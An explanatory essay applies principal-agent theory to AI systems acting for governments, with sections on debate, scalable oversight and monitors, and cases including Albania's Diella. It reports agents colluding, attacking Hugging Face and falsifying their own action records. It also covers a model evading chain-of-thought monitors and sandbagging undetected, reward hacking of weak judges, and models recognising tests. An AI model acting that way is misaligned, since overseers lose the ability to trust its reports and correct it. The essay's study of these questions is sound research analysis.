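An AI system has some advantages as an agent that no legislature could get from a civil servant. Testing is the most obvious. A fault that appears once in 1,000 decisions will appear at least once in 3,000 independent trials about 95 per cent of the time. No candidate for an official post would sit through 3,000 trials, and none could forget each one before the next. (The examiner still has to recognise the fault, and the earlier problem of candidates who recognise a test remains.)

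When an AI system is copied, testing one copy is informative about all of them, and one repair can fix them all. But copying also removes an unplanned safeguard, which is that different officials' errors can cancel out. Suppose 100 benefits officers split a million claims equally. Half of them overpay by £10 a claim and half underpay by £10, so total spending is correct, although many claimants are paid the wrong amount. If 100 copies of one system replace them and each overpays by £10 a claim, the ministry loses £10 million.

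Records of an AI system's actions can be far more complete than those of a human agent's, which helps with hidden action. Principals could use a log to check whether the system examined the evidence on the solvent or copied a neighbouring country's limit. The log is a less reliable guide to why the system chose a particular limit. According to Kolt, it is an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know".

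The most radical advantage of an AI agent is that its preferences can be redesigned. A legislature can't retrain its toxicologists to care slightly more about water bills, so it has to look for a candidate with the right views. With an AI system, somebody, usually a company rather than the legislature, can try to reduce b directly. If this works, the principal hardly needs to enforce a contract, because the terms become part of what the agent tries to do. The hard part is then writing the right terms and checking that training instilled them.

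### Whose agent is it?

Suppose an environment ministry hires a contractor to build a tool that estimates safe limits for chemicals. The contractor builds it on a model that an AI company trained. The AI company is the developer, the contractor is the operator, and the ministry official who queries the tool is the user.

Developers now publish documents that rank these parties. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules came first, then the instructions of whoever builds a service on the model, and then the user's. Text that the model merely reads, such as a web page or an attached file, had no authority by default. Without this last rule, a manufacturer of solvents could direct the system by putting instructions in its comments on a proposed limit.

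Parliament and the voters have no rank of their own in such a chain. A statute affects the system only if the company, the contractor or the official turns it into an instruction, or if the system takes the law into account without being told to.

| Party | How it can direct the system | What it can do about bad work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | Trains it and writes the highest-ranking rules | Retrain or withdraw it |
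| Contractor | Writes standing instructions within those rules | Change the instructions or switch to another model |
| Official | Asks questions and sets tasks | Ignore the answer or complain |
| Parliament | Makes laws that bind the ministry or the company | Forbid the use, impose fines or refuse the money |
| Citizens | Have no direct means | Vote, complain or sue |

An agent that obeys a clear ranking of its principals can't choose among conflicting instructions, as a human agency sometimes can. This benefits the principal at the top but leaves lower-ranking ones exposed to changes they didn't decide on. If the company releases a new version and the tool's estimate for the solvent falls from 10 to 8, the estimate has changed without a decision by anyone in the ministry. The ministry could notice the change by running old cases through both versions, but it would struggle to tell which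 version was right.

Kolt doubts that AI agents offer their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of a human agent, because for-profit companies build the most advanced systems. For example, a system might use confidential information to help train a new model that the user didn't ask for. Loyalty would require the system to disclose this conflict of interest, which users may not know exists.

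The chain can grow from the other end too, because AI agents can create further agents to help them. American law normally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the system that created it or also to the human at the start of the chain. Reporting to both seems clearly better for the ministry, since otherwise it would learn about the subagent's mistakes only from the agent that had appointed it. (These rules are analogies. The leading American statement of agency law currently treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and not as an agent.)

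### When a misaligned system is still worth using

A ministry that can't redesign an AI system has to decide whether to use it as it is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when delegating to such a system is rational for a principal who is uncertain about the agent's values and abilities. It considers the agent's accuracy, its alignment with the principal's values, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

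Their first result is that a principal would be willing to hand over any decision only if the agent were almost perfectly aligned with her. If she learned exactly what the agent believed and valued, she could never prefer one action to another unless the agent did too.

A narrower delegation requires much less. Suppose a principal will face one bet on rain, and thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. Her forecaster is far too cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance of rain when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. She should let it decide whether to take the bet, whatever the odds, because it will never do worse than she would alone and will sometimes do better. Yet if she heard its forecast, she would often disagree with its choice. For example, if the bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is at least 90 per cent, the forecaster will refuse it even when rain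 is certain.

To compare the two options in general, Herrmann and colleagues score decisions about whether to accept gambles:

score = expected loss from wrong decisions − expected gain from right ones

Wrong decisions are accepting a gamble that loses and refusing one that would have won. The gain counts only winning gambles that the decision-maker accepts. A lower score is better, so the principal should delegate when:

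score of the agent on the gambles it would meet ≤ score of the principal on the gambles she would meet

In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach five. Each person is equally likely to meet any of the boxes they can reach.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Decision | Who can reach it |
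| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Alice's score is 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11, and Bob's is 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, so she should delegate to him even though he is no cleverer than she is. Herrmann and colleagues add that she should still delegate if he is slightly misaligned and charges a fee smaller than the difference between their scores.

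But the scores overstate that margin. They differ by 1.46, while Alice's average payoff rises by only 1.23, from 0.67 alone to 1.9 with Bob. The score penalises both of them for missing the 2 and the 3 in the third box but gives no credit for avoiding the −10, and this affects Alice's score more because that box is a larger share of what she meets. A fee of 1.4 would pass the test on scores but leave her with 0.5, less than the 0.67 she gets alone. A principal who cares about total payoffs should compare those instead of scores.

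Reach can also hurt Alice. Suppose Bob has access to a sixth box that he opens for his own reasons. If opening it leaves Alice worse off by more than 5.5, she would do better without him. She can calculate this only if she knows the box exists and roughly what is in it, which she doesn't when there is an option gap. The formula is therefore most useful for narrow jobs where the principal can describe the decisions that will come up, and those are also the jobs where imperfect alignment is easiest to accept.

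### Do all the checks fail together?

Even a narrow job needs somebody to watch how the agent does it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and holds real but constitutionally limited authority. Rost assumes the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, and asks whether people could hold it to account.

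Accountability in his framework has three parts. Transparency means that overseers can see what the agent did and why, answerability means that a suitable body can make the agent justify its actions, and sanction means that bad performance has consequences. For example, a central bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies to legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are uninformative, the testimony and the appointment still provide some control.

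Rost argues that this independence disappears when the gap in capability becomes extreme, because all three parts rely on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. With a gap that large, the overseers can't follow the minutes, assess the testimony, or tell when to replace the agent.

Suppose three independent checks each catch 60 per cent of the bad decisions that overseers are able to judge. Together they catch 94 per cent of those decisions. If overseers can judge only one decision in ten, the three checks catch about 9 per cent of all bad decisions, and more checks of the same kind could never raise that above 10 per cent. But adding a check that doesn't depend on the overseers' judgement, and that catches 30 per cent of all bad decisions by itself, would raise the total to about 37 per cent.

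The main question is therefore whether overseers can check an agent without sharing its expertise. Rost's definition nearly rules this out, because he calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the usual mechanisms. His historical cases are more encouraging. The Senate didn't need to understand warfare to know when a Roman dictator's six-month term had ended, and inflation is just as easy to compare with a central bank's target.

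So sanctions don't always depend on evaluation. A legislature can make a system's authority expire every two years, or end its contract if the solvent concentration in tap water hasn't halved by a set date. Rost concedes that sanction is the most tractable of the three parts, but doubts that it would work against an agent able to circumvent it. That is a serious worry. The Senate's time limit would also have been useless against a dictator whose army refused to go home. But the worry concerns the overseers' power rather than their understanding.

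The assumption of transparency still partly holds. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see an agent's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they couldn't follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. Even an incomprehensible agent leaves records, and an ordinary auditor who doesn't understand the system's toxicology could use them to check whether it exceeded its budget or contacted a solvent manufacturer it had orders to avoid.

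Answerability is weakened most, because a committee gains little from demanding a justification it can't assess, and a very capable agent could presumably make almost any decision sound justified. The committee could demand testable predictions instead, but it would then be judging the agent by results again.

All these checks are crude. An automatic expiry date removes good agents along with bad ones, and a target protects only the outcomes it measures. Rost also warns that a very capable system could anticipate and shape the figures overseers use to judge it. A state can make this harder by having a separate office collect the figures, as many countries do with inflation.

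Rost classifies the failure of accountability as contingent, meaning technical progress might repair it, although he thinks the way its parts fail together may be more deeply rooted. He suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, and perhaps having several systems check one another. The first suggestion is hard to maintain because, as he also notes, legislatures that see a system perform well in one area will reasonably give it others. For example, a ministry pleased with a system's work on filters, where a laboratory can measure the result within a year, might let it set the limit for the solvent, where no laboratory can do that.

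## Whether weaker overseers can check a stronger agent

When no laboratory can test an AI system's work, another AI system might be able to check it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either. Debate relies on a second informant who knows the subject and has interests opposed to the first's, which is one of the conditions Lupia and McCubbins set out for learning from someone who might lie.

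An invented example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Two systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can only add two numbers at a time. Each system states a total for the first half of the list and another for the second half. Since their overall sums differ, they disagree about at least one of the halves. They split that half in two and do the same again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. At each split she does two additions to check that each system's halves add up to the total it claimed, so she does about 20 additions instead of the 1,023 needed to sum the whole list.

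*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result that the three researchers proved. If both systems argue as well as possible, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. (A computer could answer these questions with a reasonable amount of memory, but it might need longer than the age of the universe.)

Policy arguments rarely reduce to a fact that the judge can look up. Two systems arguing about the solvent could end up disagreeing only about which curve to fit to the rat studies. A dishonest system could also present an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw in it.

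### Debate before a less informed judge

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In the early experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Under the simplified formula for the value of advice, an adviser equally likely to be an ally or an opponent is worth nothing to the judge, however much it knows.

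Results up to 2024 were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found debate helped when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year found little or no benefit for judges who already had the relevant material. So debate seemed to help more when judges lacked information than when they had it but struggled to evaluate it.

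*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Each person chose between two statements about a technical subject that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the debate condition, they then read a short debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general subject, so that the researchers could test whether debate would correct it.

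Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that the formula predicts.

The evidence for debate is weaker than this comparison suggests. The percentages imply only 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, 57.6 per cent isn't reliably better than a coin toss, and the 9-point difference between the groups could easily be luck. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

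Combining judgments helped more. When the researchers pooled votes after the debate and gave confident judges more weight, groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 45.8 per cent before it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Judges were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 75 per cent when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A principal could choose to act on only these confident judgments, but they made up just 28 per cent of the total.

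Weaker AI systems were less dependable judges than one would expect from these figures for people. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Most other models showed no clear change. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

The make-up of a panel mattered more than its size. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent. Fifty auditors who trained in the same place have a similar weakness. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent.

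Elasky and colleagues investigated why a second system sometimes helps a weak judge and sometimes doesn't. They used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. A strong system proposes a solution, a critic running on the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge gives the verdict. The baseline was a consultant that defends its own answer, which is a fairer comparison than one that defends an assigned answer. The last column of the table gives the critic's effect, in points, on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

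| Stronger system | Judge | Stronger system solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The critic could help despite a wide gap in ability. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked much less themselves once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Lupia and McCubbins's account of a useful verifier.

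An AI critic would easily meet the first of these conditions, since it would know more toxicology than a legislature does. The second is much harder to meet, because if the critic objects that the agency misread a study of rat livers, most legislators can't judge for themselves whether the objection is right.

### Training against a weak judge

A weak judge can do more lasting harm during training, because a system that learns from a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems and had a weaker model, which could solve about 67 per cent of them, judge its solutions. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. A committee that judged an agency by its own satisfaction would likewise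 be treating approval as evidence of good work.

The researchers then trained the model as a critic too, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained on the true answers. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round in which the model answered the critic made up for this.

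In early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge was biased towards length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, though they also make a complicated error harder to explain. Even a principal who understands no mathematics could enforce such a limit.

### Success rates as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between overseer and agent with Elo ratings, which come from chess:

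chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about once in eleven attempts. The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in four games. The games were a debate judged by the overseer, a game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, a search for a flaw that a model has hidden in a computer program, and a role-play in which a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping its company.

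Engels and colleagues used the trends in these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general capability. They estimated 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the villagers, 10 per cent for the hidden flaw and 9.4 per cent for the escape. The figure for debate is by far the highest, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

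The trends as capability increases are more encouraging for debate. More capable judges were better at deciding debates, but more capable debaters weren't noticeably better at winning them. If that continued, improving the judge would be worthwhile however good the debaters became. With hidden flaws, though, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. To illustrate their formulas with invented ratings, suppose the agent is 400 points ahead in general, but the overseer has an easier job, which is worth 300 points to it. Checking the agent directly succeeds 36 per cent of the time. With one system in between, each link succeeds 64 per cent of the time, so both succeed 41 per cent of the time. With three in between, there are four links,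 and all four succeed 33 per cent of the time.

If the job doesn't make checking easier than cheating, direct checking succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and adding one intermediary reduces this to 6 per cent. Longer chains therefore help only when checking is easier than cheating, and only up to a certain length.

None of the games is much like making policy. The debates were about questions with known answers, the programs were short, and another model decided whether the system in the role-play had escaped. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive, and models may behave differently without that instruction.

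People who oversee real work can fail without noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. The overseers ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied greatly. In the debates, the judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy, perhaps because they had heard somebody argue the other side. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that an organisation able to oversee its systems may still decide not to because oversight costs too much, a temptation that Gailmard's committees also faced.

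### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, verification can work well even when the agent knows far more than the overseer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in the summer of 2026, reports that an unreleased version of its Astra model solved ten research problems. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a simple program to check. Someone who could never have found the proof and can't follow it can still run the program to see whether every step is valid.

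This is stronger protection than any rival informant could offer, because it works even if the agent is disloyal. Ordinary proofs are much harder to check. In February OpenAI had published attempts at ten other research problems without such certificates, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A certificate covers only what somebody has stated formally. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which contradicted OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. So people can trust each proof without knowing how reliable the model is, but a ministry would need to know the model's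 reliability before giving it work that nobody can check.

A few policy questions have a checker of this kind. It is hard to draw 50 constituencies of nearly equal population that keep towns together, but a short program can confirm that a proposed map meets both conditions. Similar programs could check that a hospital rota gives every nurse enough rest or that a budget adds up. The map program can't confirm that no better map exists, or that equal population is the right aim.

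For the solvent, a program could confirm that the agency's limit follows from its data, its chosen curve and a statutory target of one extra cancer per million people. It couldn't confirm that the curve was right. Breaking a question into parts and checking what can be checked would still be useful, because it would show which choices the minister is taking on trust.

### Checkers that aren't independent

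Several AI monitors, like several auditors, help much less if they all make the same mistakes, and they don't help at all if they co-operate with the agent.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of many of its agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. METR's outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

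The incident shows that a principal can't assume its systems are independent just because it meant to keep them apart. It leaves open whether debaters would collude, because these agents weren't monitors and they shared an aim, whereas the two sides in a debate have opposing aims.

The incident also weakens the argument that complete records make AI agents easier to oversee than officials. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

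Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts worried that other companies would take Astra's design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning.

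OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. The drop is hard to interpret, for the same reason that Weingast and Moran couldn't learn much from counting hearings. If monitors catch 80 per cent of 100 bad actions, they raise 80 flags. They would raise 40 if the model took half as many bad actions, but also if it took just as many and they caught only 40 per cent. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the improvement is real, and the worrying results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. But the number of flags becomes weaker evidence as models get better at evading monitors.

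Hidden tests have a related problem, which is that the agent may recognize them. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and reasoned at length about its scoring, but they got an important part of it wrong because they expected a check that OpenAI hadn't built. A principal can benefit from such mistakes, but relying on them would be unwise as models improve.

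### An agent that can change the principal's mind

All these checks assume the overseer knows what she wants and the agent doesn't change her preferences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how easily AI systems can change people's views. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

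AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the subjects, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers.

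The researchers told the systems to persuade, so the results don't show that an AI adviser would try to change a minister's aims without being told to. Some people may also have learned something true, but participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. How much they suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

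The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the volume of text they produced. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. A legislature could impose a similar limit on its advisers even if it could not judge any of their claims, but it would lose some useful information.

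The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But most of them had talked to the system only briefly, and a minister who takes advice from it every day would hear new arguments long before the old ones wore off.

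## Public decisions handed to AI and how citizens respond

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as the minister in charge of public procurement. Diella had until then been a digital assistant on the government's website for public services. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Corruption in procurement is a serious problem in Albania, where prosecutors have charged 30 former high officials in corruption cases. In the terms of the spatial model, Rama was offering an agent with zero bias, since software has no personal ties to contractors.

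The legal documents were more modest than the announcement. Two presidential decrees made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and DW notes that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140. According to Fortune (2025), the opposition boycotted the vote, and 39 of its members later asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella.

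The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, with two judges dissenting, and published its reasons a month later. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court found no general rule in the decrees that it could review, and held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute about constitutional powers. The court also described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It held that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power answers for anything he does with the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human oversight of such systems and a way to suspend one if somebody may have tampered with its data.

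So Diella has no legal authority to make its own decisions, and Rama can override it or switch it off. There is no sign that anyone has needed to do either. A year after the announcement, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model that would give AI the largely clerical work of analysing risks and preparing documents.

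Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, explains that amendments to the country's procurement law passed in 2024 let AI help draft requests for bids, run electronic auctions and monitor contracts. AI may also automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint. The amendments don't settle who would monitor the system or who would be liable for its mistakes. The provision on complaints deserves the most attention because complaints from losing bidders are a form of fire-alarm oversight, and software would help control whether they halt a tender.

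Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has since promised that losing bidders can check every page of the process by hand. This is a good alarm in that a rival builder knows what a road should cost and has a strong reason to look. But it won't protect taxpayers if the bidders have agreed on an inflated price, because the loser is then part of the deal.

The system may also be biased. Brojka warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour firms that won them through hidden corruption, and would make their next win look legitimate. The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over suspected bid-rigging, although ABC Color reports no sign that anyone misused the platform. Someone who controls the system could influence every tender, not only those a single bribed official handles.

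### Drafting and reviewing rules

A less famous AI project in Albania may affect more of the country's law. To join the European Union, Albania must align its laws with EU law, and it uses AI to translate the EU texts and help work out the changes. Ministries can correct the output and parliament still has to pass the laws. But Brojka notes that the government introduced the system without much public scrutiny, so outsiders can't easily tell how often anyone has overruled it.

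The United States government has used AI to find regulations to remove. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The department planned to have it examine about 200,000 federal regulations and mark roughly half for elimination because no statute required them. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. The tool had no legal power to repeal anything, and staff could reject its suggestions. One employee told the newspaper that it had misread correctly worded rules several times.

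People formally made the final decisions in both countries, but the value of that safeguard depends on how closely they read. If three officials had shared the housing department's 1,000 sections over ten working days, each would have had about 33 a day, or a quarter of an hour for each section and the statute behind it. That is enough time to catch a crude mistake but probably not a subtle one.

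### An experiment on trust and control

Few citizens have yet dealt with an AI system that decides anything about them, so Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described such systems to people in the United Kingdom and asked how they felt. They analysed answers from 1,198 respondents, who each read three short texts, one each on tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions.

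For each subject, each respondent saw one of five versions, chosen at random. One described officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it and the benefits this would bring. The other three repeated those benefits and added a drawback taken from principal-agent theory.

| Version of the text | Average felt loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
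| Benefits, but the state comes to depend on AI and loses its own skills | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but people may be unable to challenge decisions | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody can easily see how the system decides | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but made people feel less in control. Reading about any of the drawbacks lowered trust below its level in the version with officials. Among respondents who read about dependence, 81.6 per cent scored above the midpoint of the scale for loss of control, compared with 45.4 per cent of those who read that officials did the work. (The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share of the officials group who wanted more AI in government, so one of the two figures may be an error.) Depending on the drawback described, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of respondents wanted less AI.

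Wuttke and colleagues fear a pattern they call "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works, uses more of it, and loses public support when people notice they have given up control they can no longer take back. Voters might experience the competence–control dilemma in this way.

Participants were randomly assigned to the texts, so the texts almost certainly caused the differences in their answers. The result for benefits alone is more striking because the AI text contained only good news and its readers still felt they had lost some control, which the tone of the text can't explain.

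The results for the drawbacks are easier to explain away. The texts about AI described a serious problem, while the comparison text about officials wasn't designed to raise one. A respondent who read that overworked caseworkers seldom explain their decisions and that appeals take a year might also have felt a loss of control. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of bad news, the experiment would need a version in which human officials had the same faults.

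A vignette study also can't show that people would notice dependence without being told about it, or that the feeling would last until an election. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel who answered minutes after reading about an imaginary service. The study also measures how much control people feel they have, which can differ from how much they actually have. A state could be losing the skill to take a job back from AI while its citizens, hearing only about shorter queues, trust it more. Those citizens would not object until someone told them about the loss.

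### Borrowing from administrative law

Courts have spent decades supervising agencies that know more than judges do, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes using their methods to supervise AI. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the capability level at which a company must run full safety tests on a new model, but the methods would apply to other decisions too.

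The first is to limit what anyone may delegate. An AI system would get a specific task with clear guidance, and people would keep certain decisions or supervise them closely. Caputo suggests doing this for the most critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. The system would also have to give reasons, consider all the evidence on record and respond to public comments. In the example of safety tests, the system would do the research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject.

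American law enforces these limits unevenly. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges decide for themselves what the law means. They still defer substantially to agencies on technical facts. Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to settle a question of great economic or political importance. On other questions, it may delegate freely as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle", a lenient test that the court kept in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. In that case, the court also let a federal commission rely on a private company's financial projections because the commission kept the final decision. An agency that relied on an AI system would probably argue that it had kept the final decision too.

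Caputo argues that rules about process can partly make up for a reviewer's ignorance of the subject. A 1983 Supreme Court case he cites supports this. The road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that drivers would detach the belts. The court needed no engineering expertise to object that the agency hadn't explained why it didn't just require airbags.

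In 1976, in a case about lead in petrol, judges argued about how to review decisions based on science they might not understand. David Bazelon thought that judges who couldn't follow the science should only check the procedure. Harold Leventhal thought they had to learn enough science to check the reasoning. Leventhal's approach gives stronger protection while judges can keep up, but if an agent is too capable for them to check its reasoning, they can only use Bazelon's.

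The table sorts the main doctrines by what they demand of the reviewer.

| Doctrine | What the reviewer checks | What she has to understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on delegation | Whether the decision was one that people had reserved | The law, and roughly what the decision does |
| Duty to answer comments | Whether each serious objection got a reply | Very little, unless she wants to know if the reply is any good |
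| Duty to give the true reasons | Whether the stated reason led to the decision | How the agent reached the decision |
| "Hard look" review | Whether the evidence supports the decision | The subject itself |
| Human sign-off | Whether the decision should go ahead | The subject, or the agent's past record |

The duty to give true reasons is especially interesting for AI because a reviewer can enforce it without sharing the agent's expertise. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The judges could tell from the documents, without any skill in statistics, that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards.

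Caputo hopes that reading a model's written reasoning, or examining its internal workings, could make this check more reliable for AI than it is for officials. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning weakens that hope. Stated reasons are also weaker evidence if an AI system can write a polished case for each of ten incompatible rules in an afternoon.

Public comment remains more useful because it lets citizens tell the agent things it doesn't know. Even if an agent is an expert in toxicology, a town's residents may know about an old private well that appears on no map. Their comments can improve the decision without giving them the power to stop it.

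### Auditors and human overseers

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. In principal-agent theory, this is "police patrol" oversight that the legislature delegates to an outside auditor, who becomes another agent. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the safety tests it promised. Judging whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous model is much harder, and the auditor may know less about that than the company does. These audits also examine the developer, so they wouldn't show the environment ministry whether the system's limit for the solvent was right.

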